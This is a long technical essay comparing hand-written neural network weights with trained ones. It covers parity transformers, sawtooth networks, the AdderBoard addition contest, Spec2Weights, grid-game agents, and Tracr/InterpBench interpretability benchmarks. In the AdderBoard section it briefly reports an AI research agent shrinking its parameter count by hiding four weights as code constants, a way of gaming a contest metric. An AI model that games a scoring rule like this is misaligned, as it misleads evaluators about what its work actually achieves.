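Training made the networks worse in all nine cases, so the starting weights weren't minima of these objectives. Without a penalty, however, the networks got only very slightly worse. The test loss weights strings by their probability, so it could also miss failures on long strings.

Description length has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow, so Abudy and colleagues minimized it with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks. When the algorithm could change only the weights, the networks for six tasks stayed within 0.8% of the optimum under description length, while some ended up more than 38% above it under other objectives. When it could also change the architecture, it shrank a network for a small fragment of English from 870 bits to 414, but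 the test loss rose to 2% above the optimum. These results show that the choice of objective matters, but they don't provide a way to reach perfect solutions by gradient descent.

### A transformer that small errors break

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that computes the parity of a string of any length. An extra token at position 0 collects the answer. Let n be the number of tokens, including this one, and k the number of ones. The network works in three steps:

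- The first attention layer gives every position equal weight, so it computes the average k/n.
- At each position i, three ReLUs compute σ(k − i − 1) − 2σ(k − i) + σ(k − i + 1), divided by n. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else, so it marks position k.
- The second attention layer has one head that gives more weight to odd positions and one that gives more weight to even positions. The difference between the heads is positive if the marked position is odd.

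If n is even, the final score is 2·tanh(c)/n² for odd parity and its negative for even parity, where c is a positive constant. With 99 bits and c = 1, the score is about 0.00015, which corresponds to a probability of 50.004%. The network got every answer right in tests with up to 1,000 bits, but with almost no confidence. Layer normalization can fix this by rescaling a list of numbers to a standard spread, which can amplify small differences.

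Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads from random weights, but none learned parity under any of the many settings they tried. To see why, they took the constructed network and varied the single weight that computes k/n. The loss oscillated rapidly as they moved the weight away from its correct value of 1, because a small change can make the network mark the wrong position. If the string has 50 ones and the weight is 1.02, the network marks position 51 and gives the opposite answer. At 1.01, it marks positions 50 and 51 equally, and they cancel. With 500 ones, a weight of 1.002 is enough to reverse the answer. The slope of such a curve, which training follows, rarely points towards the correct value.

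Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that any other construction would also be fragile on long inputs. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no function is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, it is n for parity, about √n for majority and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

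Suppose a transformer outputs 1 or −1, and we change its weights slightly in a random direction. However small the change, on long enough inputs the mean squared change in the output is at least the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length n, apart from a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity this ratio is 1, the same error as outputting 0 for every input. For the other two functions, the ratio approaches 0 as the inputs get longer.

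The cause is that attention layers average their inputs. Changing one of n input bits typically changes an average by only about 1/n, so a network that computes parity has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalization can do this when the numbers it normalizes have a very small spread, because it divides by that spread. A small random change in the weights usually increases the spread, which removes most of the amplification.

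Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with a separate network for each length. The minima for parity were sharper for longer inputs, so small changes in the weights had larger effects. The minima for the other functions were orders of magnitude flatter. During training on parity, the sharpness jumped just as the loss fell.

These runs also show that transformers can learn parity when inputs are short and all the same length. With 25 bits, 39 runs succeeded, but Hahn and Rofin left out the failed runs, so the success rate is unclear. Their theorem covers only very long inputs and describes the shape of the loss, not how training proceeds. It best explains why networks that learn parity on short inputs fail on longer ones, since even a tiny deviation from the exact solution matters once the input is long enough.

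The problem disappears if the network can write down intermediate results. A network that outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on needs only its previous answer and one new bit at each step. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the minima for this version stayed flat even at around 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that sensitivity also grows in proportion to input length for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a new three-layer construction, which shows again that a solution exists but doesn't make parity easier to learn.

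### Sawtooth functions and ordinary networks

A deep network can compute parity with far fewer units than the one-layer formula uses. The building block is a tent function of one input between 0 and 1:

T(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)

The tent function T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T to its own output produces two tents, each half as wide, because the input to the second T goes from 0 to 1 and back. Each further layer doubles the number of pieces, so ten layers of two units produce a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units, one for each point where two pieces meet. The same 20 units compute the parity of 1,024 bits if the input is the sum of the bits divided by 1,024.

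Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) explains the general principle that adding two functions with k and l pieces gives at most about k + l pieces, while feeding one into the other can give k·l. A year later, Telgarsky used sawtooth functions to prove that shallow networks need exponentially many units to approximate some functions that small deep networks compute (described in the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, 2026).

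Ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than this. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that in a network with typical random weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. A unit adds a knot each time its total input crosses zero. In a random network, this total seldom crosses zero more than a few times, so each unit usually adds only a few knots. A random network with 20 units therefore typically has on the order of 20 pieces, not 1,024.

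The sawtooth is also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, most of the pieces disappeared. The tents have to be the right height for the doubling to continue. For instance, if one layer's output never rises above ½, the second unit in the next layer never switches on and the number of pieces doesn't double.

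Training didn't change the number of pieces much. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits until they classified 95–98% of test images correctly, and counted the pieces along lines through the input space. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training and then recovered, but never came near the exponential maximum.

Recognizing digits may not require many pieces, so this experiment alone doesn't show that training can't produce them. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorize data, which should encourage as many pieces as possible. The number of on-off patterns still stayed within their estimate for random networks, the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs.

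The starting weights and the way training adjusts them are part of the reason. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) describes a network in which training adjusts the positions of the tents' peaks instead of the individual weights. A formula computes the weights from these positions, so gradient descent can move the peaks but can't destroy the tents. The number of linear pieces therefore doubles with each layer throughout training.

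*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, July 2026) changes how we should measure the advantage of depth. It defines a ReLU network's complexity by its weights instead of its number of units, multiplying the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adding up the products. For one-input networks, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that extra layers can reduce this complexity by at most a constant factor, however many layers there are. With one hidden layer, the complexity of the 1,024-piece sawtooth is at least its total slope change, which is 1,023 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million. The deep version has small individual weights, but they multiply from layer to layer, so its complexity is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, leaving out the biases.

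Nakhleh and Nowak's result shows that the sawtooth network's small size depends on weights multiplying across layers. The squared weights of the ten-layer network add up to only about 385, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary weight decay prevents training from finding a sawtooth.

### Training on the intermediate steps

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried training networks on more than the final answer. Each input was a set of k images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and the correct output was the parity of the slopes. When they trained only on this output, learning became much slower as k grew, and for large enough k they observed no progress in 20,000 steps. When they also trained on the correct slope for each image, 2,500 steps were enough for much better results. The network was the same in both cases, so it could represent the solution even when training failed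 to find it.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to complete algorithms. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. Running a program produces a trace, which records the value of every variable before and after each layer. Shaw and colleagues used these traces as training targets, so the network had to reproduce each step of the program. They trained only the feedforward weights, which update each position separately, and took all the other weights, including those for attention, from the compiler.

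They tested three programs for parity. All three compiled networks were perfect on strings of 21 to 40 bits. After training on traces from strings of up to 20 bits, the results were different:

| Program | How it works | Trained on traces, tested on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative positions | Updates the parity one bit at a time, looking one place to the left | Works at all tested lengths |
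| Sequential, absolute positions | Does the same, but looks up each position by its number | Fails |
| Sum and remainder | Counts the ones, then checks whether the count is even | Fails if there are more ones than in training |

Traces closed the gap for one program but not for the other two, because short strings don't use every part of those two programs. A network that has never received position 30, or a count of 30, has no data from which to learn the corresponding weights.

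Shaw and colleagues turned this into a test that requires no training. They call a program's set of rules minimal for some training data if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change a result on those data. They proved that the compiled feedforward weights are a strict local optimum of the trace loss with a penalty on the weights if and only if the rules are minimal, at least when one weight changes at a time. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this optimum. The rule for a count of 30, for example, has no effect on strings of 20 bits, so keeping it doesn't lower the trace loss on those strings. Removing the unnecessary parts of each program correctly predicted which trained networks would work on longer strings.

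With ordinary training on inputs and final answers, none of the transformers learned an algorithm that worked for all lengths. They handled some longer strings but failed on strings with more ones than appeared in training, as did the networks trained on traces of the counting program. The counting program needs just one layer, while the sequential program needs about one layer per bit. But the minimal counting program has 31 rules and the sequential one with relative positions has only 7, so this similarity is surprising if we expect training to prefer simple programs.

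Extra layers didn't help with a harder task either. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program for SCAN, a test in which a network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled network solved every example, using up to 512 layers. Transformers trained in the ordinary way generalized poorly, even with as many as 256 layers in each of their two halves.

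## What happens when written and trained weights are compared on the same task?

Shaw and colleagues wrote the programs and trained the networks that they compared. In 2026 a contest called AdderBoard opened this kind of comparison to anyone. Contestants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, either by training it or by choosing its weights themselves.

### Two lists for one task

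The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos started AdderBoard after asking two AI coding agents to train the smallest adder they could. Claude Code came back with 6,080 parameters (weights and biases) and Codex with 1,644. The contest has four main rules:

- The network needs at least one attention layer and must write the sum one digit at a time, with each digit it has written becoming part of the input for the next.
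- The code that runs the network must be general. It can't pair up digits or keep track of carries, and it should work for another task if someone swaps in other weights.
- An entry qualifies if it gets at least 99% of the test sums right. The test has 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, including sums with the longest chains of carries.
- The qualifying entry with the fewest parameters wins.

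One list is for trained weights, which may come from any general-purpose training algorithm, and another is for hand-coded weights. Papailiopoulos describes a hand-coded entry as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights.

In late February 2026, the smallest listed hand-coded adder had 36 parameters and the smallest listed trained one had 311. By April, those figures had fallen to 10 and 62. Outside the lists, a trained adder with 57 parameters was published in March and a hand-coded one with 5 in October.

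### Adding without carrying

The contestant behind the 36-parameter network explains its design in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*. The network writes the answer from left to right. It holds the whole sum in a single number, so it never has to deal with carries:

- The first layer finds each digit's place value from its distance to the last marker (the start of the text, the plus sign or the equals sign). The attention weight on a marker shrinks tenfold with each further position. The layer then multiplies each digit by its place value.
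- The second layer averages these products over all positions, counting the digits of the answer written so far as negative. The average is proportional to the part of the sum that is still missing.
- For each candidate digit d, the last units measure how far the missing part is from d + ½ times the current place value. The closest candidate gets the highest score.

Take 58 + 67 = 125. For the first digit, the missing part is 1.25 hundreds. The nearest of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on is 1.5, so the network writes 1. This leaves 25, or 2.5 tens, so it writes 2. The remaining 5 is halfway between 4.5 and 5.5, so the last digit needs separate treatment to round up.

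Ordinary attention makes exact powers of ten difficult, because softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. The design therefore uses a variant with an extra 1 in the denominator:

e^(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))

A bias of −30 keeps all the scores x far below zero, so the denominator is almost exactly 1 and lowering a score by log 10 divides its weight by ten. The network also needs 64-bit arithmetic, since the sum can have 11 digits and 32-bit numbers hold only about seven.

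The designer doubts that training could find these weights. The scores for the candidate digits are huge, which would probably make training unstable, and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit arithmetic. This is a reasonable guess, but the account reports no attempt to train the network.

### What counts as a parameter?

AdderBoard counts a number once even if the network uses it in several places, and it doesn't count fixed position codes. The resulting count is debatable. By its designer's count, the 36-parameter network has 95 parameters if every nonzero weight counts, 36 if weights that only copy a value don't count, and 28 if the candidate digits reuse the numbers that represent the input digits. Using a different position code in some places would bring this to about 22, and leaving out the input representations would bring it to about 12. The code collection *TinyAdder* also has a nine-parameter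 version, which is described there as pushing the rules.

The October record raised the same problem. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent, built on a language model, that designed the 5-parameter adder in eight minutes. The adder passed all 10,010 test sums. In the next session, the agent reduced the count to one parameter by turning four weights into constants in the Python code. Ganesan then counted such constants as weights, which restored the total of five. The paper lists the earlier record as 6 parameters, which is disputed, or 10 under strict counting.

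The investment firm Paradigm runs a similar contest with a stricter rule for counting parameters. Its *About the Addition Competition* states that the count includes frozen parameters, trainable parameters and most other stored numbers.

These conventions greatly affect the gap between the lists. In February, the trained record was almost nine times the hand-coded one, but only about three times if we count all 95 nonzero weights. Counting parameters also ignores the information in the architecture and in the digits of each number, which a measure such as description length would include.

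### How a new curriculum changed the success rate

The 57-parameter network comes from *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026). It has one attention layer and two feedforward units, writes digits from right to left, and gets all 10,010 test sums right.

Long chains of carries are the hardest cases. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry passes through all ten columns. For a random sum to have a chain like this, the last column must produce a carry, which has probability 0.45, and the digits in each of the other nine columns must add up to 9, which has probability 0.1 per column. This happens about once in two billion sums, so random training pairs will almost never include one.

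Zarechnev at first made 30% of the training examples rich in carries and removed them once the network got over 90% of digits right. About one run in ten succeeded with a 75-parameter network. When the share of carry-rich examples was higher, accuracy fell each time they were removed, which brought them back, and the cycle repeated. The new curriculum started with 80% carry-rich examples and reduced the share to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. All three runs then succeeded with a 74-parameter network.

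At a true success rate of 10%, three successes in a row would happen only once in a thousand tries, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But a rate of 50% would produce them one time in eight, so "100% of seeds" is too strong a claim. For the networks with 67 and 57 parameters, the *MicroAdder* repository lists one successful run each and doesn't give the number of failures. Still, the low success rate at 75 parameters resulted mainly from the training examples. Someone who had seen only the runs with that low rate could have concluded that such a small network can rarely learn addition.

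The trained network probably doesn't use the hand-coded method. It writes the digits from right to left, so it can work out each carry from the column it has just finished. There is a carry exactly when the digit it wrote is smaller than the sum of the two input digits. For example, after 7 + 5 it writes 2 or 3, which is less than 12. Zarechnev reports that the 57-parameter network passes carries through its own output. Elsewhere in the same write-up, he says that a one-layer network can't do this and has to look ahead in the input, but that is wrong when the digits are written from right to left.

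Zarechnev compares the trained adder's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 of three hand-coded adders and attributes the difference to not knowing the solution in advance. The trained adder is about one and a half times the size of those three, but eleven times the size of the 5-parameter adder. Its design also uses knowledge that its parameter count doesn't include. Its position code is fixed at values close to those a larger network had learned, and one of its attention tricks comes from a hand-coded entry. Most importantly, the hand-coded and trained lists contain different architectures. Measuring what training misses requires training an architecture for which working weights are already known.

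### Fifteen written networks

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, did this. They gave a language model a plain-language specification and a fixed architecture for each of 15 tasks. The model wrote a short Python program that sets every weight, without using any training data. They then tried to prove that the networks are correct:

| Task | Inputs that the check covers | Result |
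|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers | All 327,680 | Exact |
| Day of the week | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Exact after one correction |
| Roman numerals | 1 to 3,999 | Exact |
| Tic-tac-toe | All games | Never loses |
| Routing internet traffic | All 2³² addresses | Exact |
| Luhn checksum | All 10¹⁶ numbers with 16 digits | Exact |
| Sudoku validity | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | Exact |
| Check in chess | All boards with one white king and the kings apart | Exact |
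| Hydrogen atoms in a molecule | Neutral molecules of six elements | Exact |
| Shortest paths | All graphs with edge lengths from 1 to 5 | Exact up to distance 4,096 |
| Distances in a maze | All grids, up to 1.39 million steps | Exact |
| Finding genes | All DNA sequences | Exact |
| US income tax for 2024 | Incomes up to $2 million | Within $1.90 |
| Correcting errors in a noisy signal | Random samples | Close to the standard best decoder |
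| Direction of moving dots | Random samples | As accurate as possible |

The correction concerned a constant that the model wrote from memory as 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day.

Rounding is the main obstacle to such proofs. Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32 bits and round them, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the terms are added. But 32-bit numbers represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if all the terms are whole numbers and their absolute values add up to no more than this, no rounding occurs, whatever the order. The same is true of short binary fractions after rescaling. When no rounding occurs, running the network on every possible input is a proof.

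When there are too many inputs to check one by one, they are grouped. The Luhn network has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but its hidden units depend only on a running total, so there are only 145 possible final states, and the check takes a tenth of a second. For mazes, the check covers the 80 possible situations of a cell and its four neighbours, and induction extends the result to any grid.

The proofs also predict where a network will fail. On a path with edges of length 5, the shortest-path network first gave a wrong answer after 820 edges, at distance 4,100, as predicted. Random tests are less reliable. When the researchers changed single weights in four of the networks, 567 of the changes made a network inexact, and tests with 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of these.

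To rule out recall of known solutions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random tables, such as invented calendars and checksums. Fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network for each. Twenty-five of the first attempts were proved exact, and the other five, all for tax schedules, were within 11 cents at every whole dollar. A smaller open model passed 23 of the 30, and 25 when it could think for longer and run its code. However, the types of task were familiar, and the instructions included a hint to use a table for each digit.

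### The same architectures after training

For ten of the 15 tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained the same architectures by gradient descent. They usually tried three learning rates, two widths (the written network's width and four times that), and training with and without weight decay. For some tasks they added a curriculum. They chose the best setting using held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, then trained with it from three random starts. The table gives the range of scores over these runs for eight of the tasks. The written networks score 100% on all of these tests.

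| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luhn checksum | 10.24 million numbers | New numbers | 49–51 |
| Day of the week, one input per century | 1900–2099 | Other centuries | 7–15 |
| Day of the week, century as one number | 1900–2099 | Other centuries | 1–3 |
| Roman numerals | Random selection | The rest | 96–97 |
| Roman numerals | 1–999 | 1,000–3,999 | 0 |
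| Maze, four times the width | Grids up to 10 × 10 | New 10 × 10 grids | 98.6–99.7 |
| Maze, four times the width | Grids up to 10 × 10 | 30 × 30 grids | Below 0.2 |
| Maze, written width | Grids up to 10 × 10 | New 10 × 10 grids | 25–52 |
| Sudoku validity | New grids at each step | New grids | 100 |
| Routing | 3,000 packets | New packets | 98 |
| Check in chess | 20,000 positions | New positions | 89 |
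| Addition of 8-bit numbers | 1% of all inputs | The rest | 42–54 |

On the remaining two tasks, the trained networks counted hydrogen atoms perfectly but estimated molecular masses less accurately than the written network. They also corrected somewhat fewer errors in noisy signals.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the two sides of this comparison had different information. The writer read the specification, while training used only examples. In the calendar task, the specification covers every century, but the examples covered only dates from 1900 to 2099. The comparison therefore can't show that writing weights works better than training when both start from the same information. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also found that writers do much worse when they have to work from data.

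### Inputs that are never active

A theorem explains part of the failure on unseen centuries. The gradient for a first-layer weight is an error signal multiplied by the weight's input. If that input is 0 in every training example, the gradient is always 0, so the weight keeps its random starting value or shrinks by an amount that depends only on the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of steps. More data from the same centuries can't change this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues confirmed it by training the calendar network on 1900–2099 with Adam. The weights for the six other centuries stayed exactly where they started. The theorem covers most common optimisers, but not Adam with a weight penalty included in the gradient.

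This isn't the whole explanation, because the network did even worse when it received the century as a single number, an input that is active in training. It got at most 3% of dates right, compared with 14% for guessing, so its errors were systematic.

The second part of the theorem applies to any learner. Suppose two target functions agree on the training range, but their slopes differ by r beyond a knot K. Both functions give the same training examples, so the learner must give the same answer for both. Its error at any x beyond K is therefore at least ½·|r|·(x − K) for one of them.

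For example, two tax schedules could be identical up to $600,000, above which one stays at 35% and the other rises to 37%. At an income of $1.1 million, the tax differs by $10,000, so a learner that has only seen incomes up to $500,000 must be wrong by at least $5,000 on one of the two. Better gradient descent could not prevent this. The learner needs more data or an assumption about what tax schedules look like.

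With Roman numerals, by contrast, the letter M does occur in training, in numbers such as CM (900), so its weights receive gradients. A person could work out from CM that M stands for 1,000. But the training data contain no numerals that begin with M, and no theorem in the paper covers this failure.

### A checksum with almost no gradient signal

The Luhn checksum catches typing errors in card numbers. In a 16-digit number, we double every second digit, starting with the first, and add the two digits of any result above 9. The number is valid if the resulting digits add up to a multiple of 10. The four-digit number 5264 is valid under the same rule, because 5 doubles to 10 and becomes 1, 6 doubles to 12 and becomes 3, and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

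A written network can compute this with the slope-change construction. Every hidden unit receives the same total, which is at most 144, and each has its knot at a different whole number. The output layer combines the units into peaks at 0, 10, 20 and so on. By the formula in *Spec2Weights*, 147 hidden units are enough.

Training made no progress. To explain this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider a family of checksums in which each digit may be either doubled or left alone. They prove three things for random digits:

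- Any 15 of the 16 digits give no information about whether the number is valid. The probability stays at exactly 1/10, because the missing digit can still bring the total to any remainder.
- Two checksums that treat k positions differently, and at least one the same, have a covariance of 0.05 × 0.2ᵏ. Each one's variance is 0.09, so with five differences the correlation is only about 0.0002.
- The gradient therefore hardly depends on which checksum labels the data. For a set C of checksums that all differ in at least m positions and treat one position alike, its variance is at most G²(0.09/|C| + 0.05 × 0.2ᵐ), where |C| is the number of checksums and G² the mean squared length of the output's gradient.

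This adapts an argument about parity from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The bound is exponentially small for long numbers but weaker for 16 digits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the correlations on a set of 64 checksums with at least five differences, where the bound allows the part of the gradient that identifies the checksum to be as large as 4% of G. The actual signal may be much smaller, but the bound alone doesn't explain why training failed completely. The first result may explain more, because units in a randomly initialized network usually respond most strongly to combinations of a few inputs, and here no combination of fewer than 16 digits helps.

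The theorem also concerns identifying one checksum out of many, while the experiments trained networks on a single fixed one. The invalid numbers in the main experiment were valid ones with an error added, such as a wrong digit or two adjacent digits swapped, and the swaps leave a tiny statistical trace. The researchers therefore repeated the training with uniformly random digits and squared loss, as in the theorem. The networks ranked a valid number above an invalid one 49.9% to 50.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the results are consistent with the theorem, but they do not claim that the theorem proves training must fail.

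### A claim that tuning overturned

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had claimed that gradient descent couldn't find the rule for valid Sudoku grids, and they predicted that at least one tuned run would stay near chance. But every run reached 100% on every kind of grid, at both widths, so they withdrew the claim. The successful setting used a low learning rate, weight decay and 30,000 steps.

In the shorter runs for choosing the settings, the best network was only 60% accurate after 8,000 steps, when guessing gives 50%. Someone who stopped there could easily have repeated the mistake and published a table with 12 failed settings and a written network that gets everything right.

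Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat a failure as evidence of a particular obstacle only if it persists after tuning and a theorem supports the explanation. This is how their five types of failure fare:

| Type of failure | Examples | Persists after tuning | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Luhn checksum | Yes | In part |
| No data | Unseen centuries | Yes | Yes |
| Unfamiliar combinations | Roman numerals from 1,000 | Yes | No |
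| Errors that build up over many steps | Larger mazes | Yes | No |
| Inefficient use of data | Routing, chess, 8-bit addition | Yes | No |

The failures not covered by a theorem may be similar to the Sudoku case. On routing, even untuned training reached 100% with ten to a hundred times more data. The maze result also depends on width. The trained network that was the same size as the written one failed even on mazes as small as those in training, so only the wider network can show that errors build up on larger grids.

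Tuning was also limited, because each setting got only one random start and the examples used to choose between settings came from the training range. On the calendar task, several settings scored 100% on held-out dates between 1900 and 2099, so this procedure couldn't favour a network that would also work for other centuries.

### Learning games from levels or from source code

The difference in information is also central to *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, where Jens Lehmann compares written and trained weights on 20 families of unpublished grid games. Earlier demonstrations had used well-known games such as Breakout, for which a language model may simply remember a strategy. Here, the models received each game's source code without the test levels, and wrote the weights of a fixed network with 57,289 parameters. The table gives the percentage of games that the network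 won:

| Source of the weights | Levels available to the writer or learner | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra, with feedback | 80 | 56 |
| Trained to imitate a perfect player | 95 | 11 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 47 | 8 |
| Trained to imitate a perfect player on all levels, including the new ones | 94 | 90 |

The last row shows that the architecture has the capacity to play the new levels well, and that training can find suitable weights if it has the right examples. The poor results in the two rows above it therefore mostly reflect the information available. Learners had only 15 to 30 starting positions per game, while writers had the rules. The best programs the models wrote in ordinary Python won nearly all the games, so understanding the rules wasn't the main difficulty for the writers.

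The trained and written networks also compute different functions, even when both win often. When Lehmann changed the colours of the games, the success rate of the network in the last row fell from 90% to 26%, while that of the network written by Astra did not fall. Astra wrote the network to recognize objects by features that don't depend on particular colours, because the source code showed that colours could change.

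In another experiment, the models designed their own architectures. Astra's networks won about 90% of games on new levels. When Lehmann trained the same networks from random weights, they won 1%. Missing information can't fully explain the gap, because the same training methods had learned the available levels in the fixed network. Many of the new architectures have no gradient at a random start, and in others training diverges. Their units act like logic gates, and 93% of the written weights are exactly zero. However, each training run had at most six hours, and Lehmann notes that the result doesn't rule out that some learner could succeed. The Sudoku case suggests that the training needs more tuning before its failure counts as a limit of gradient descent.

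Starting from working weights didn't help either. Lehmann continued training 18 written versions of the fixed network by reinforcement learning, and by the first checkpoint their average success had fallen from 51% to 4%. A random change of the same size reduced it to 6%, so the direction of the update explains little of the drop. The written weights are so sensitive that random noise of one ten-millionth of their typical size lowered success to 31%. Two of three models could write weights that tolerate about 10,000 times more noise, but the first training update on these weights was 10 to 100 times larger and still removed most of their success.

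## Are constructed networks good stand-ins for trained ones?

A constructed network can be useful even when a trained one performs better, because its designer knows how it works. Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks to explain how the networks reach their answers, but can rarely check their explanations. For example, one team worked out which attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, supply the missing name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Other researchers then judged automatic methods by whether they found the same heads. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each part of the model affects the answers, and found that some parts outside this set mattered more than some inside it. A method that found different heads could therefore have been right.

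Researchers know the program behind a constructed network's weights, so they can test an interpretability method by comparing its explanation of the network with that program.

### From a program to a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language designed around the operations that transformers can perform. One example computes, for each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

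- Give each token a mark of 1 if it is x and 0 if it isn't.
- For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
- Average the marks at the selected positions.

The compiled network stores 14 numbers for each token. Twelve hold the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold the mark and the fraction. A feedforward layer works as a lookup table for the mark, and an attention head then computes the average. For the text "xacx", the network fills in these values:

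| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An attention head can't ignore a position completely, because softmax gives every position some weight. Tracr makes the weight on unselected positions negligible by giving them a score of 0 and selected positions a score of 100, so an unselected position gets only e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one. At position 3, each of the three selected positions gets almost exactly a third of the weight. Some programs select nothing at certain positions. For these programs, Tracr can give a special start token a score of 50, so that it gets almost all the weight when nothing else is selected and almost none when something is.

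A working interpretability method should show that this attention head matters, that it depends on the mark, and that the network doesn't distinguish a from c.

In a later construction, Turkcan's *Loom* (2026), the weights form a general-purpose processor with 22 instructions, and the program is part of the data the network processes. The same weights can solve a Sudoku or run the game Snake. Someone who studied only the weights could work out the instructions but not which program the network was running.

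### Making the weights look trained

Gupta and colleagues object that Tracr's networks are too unlike trained ones to be a fair test. Most of their weights and activations are zero. They also have no superposition, in which a network stores more variables than it has coordinates by letting their representations overlap. An interpretability method could do well on Tracr's networks by exploiting this layout and then fail on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues had warned of the same problem and recommended treating Tracr tests as a minimum requirement.

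They had also tried to make the networks more realistic by squeezing each token's numbers into a shorter list, training only the matrix that does the squeezing. The x-counting network worked as well with 6 numbers per token as with 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers changed noticeably. The compiled network had a separate coordinate for each place where a number could go, whereas the compressed one apparently stored the place as a single number. Even this small amount of training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

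To keep the mechanism fixed, Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to imitate the compiled one's internal computation as well as its output. They first match each part of the compiled network to a part of the new one. Then they run both networks on one text, replace the output of a matched part in each with the value it would have for a different text, and train the new network to produce the same output as the compiled one.

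For instance, the fraction at the end of "xacx" is 1/2. If we overwrite the marks with those from "aacx", which are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the compiled network outputs 1/4, and the new network has to learn to do the same. The new network's spare parts, which have no counterpart in the compiled network, could still influence the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also overwrite them and penalize any change in the output. Without this penalty, some of the spare parts did affect the answers.

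The InterpBench collection contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues plotted the weights of the network for one task, and their distribution was almost the same as in a normally trained network. They also ran ACDC, a program that searches for the important parts of a network, and removed everything it rejected. On 11 tasks, the effect on accuracy was closer to that in normally trained networks for InterpBench's networks than for Tracr's.

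But the answer key is slightly less reliable than Tracr's. When Gupta and colleagues set a part's output to zero instead of replacing it with a value from another text, some parts outside the intended mechanism affected the network's answers. In one network, at least half of these parts each changed 75% or more of the answers when set to zero. Many researchers distrust this test because zero may be a value the network never normally produces, but Gupta and colleagues accept that their answer keys may not be entirely correct.

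The training method can also distort comparisons between interpretability methods. On InterpBench, ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, while earlier tests had found little difference between them. Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, which were very small in the InterpBench networks, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they matched perfectly. Part of ACDC's lead may therefore come from how these networks were trained.

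InterpBench shows that gradient descent can reach realistic weights that carry out a given program if the training loss enforces every step, but not that ordinary training would find the same program. Similarly, Shaw and colleagues' networks learned a program when trained on its steps, but learned something else when trained only on final answers.

### A Breakout network in a single reply

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that a language model could do the compiling itself. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the rules and source code of three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games used to test learning algorithms. Astra wrote all the weights for each game in one reply, without tools or feedback. For comparison, the researchers trained networks with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

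A team at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. The table combines the scores in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) with the original scores as given in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026).

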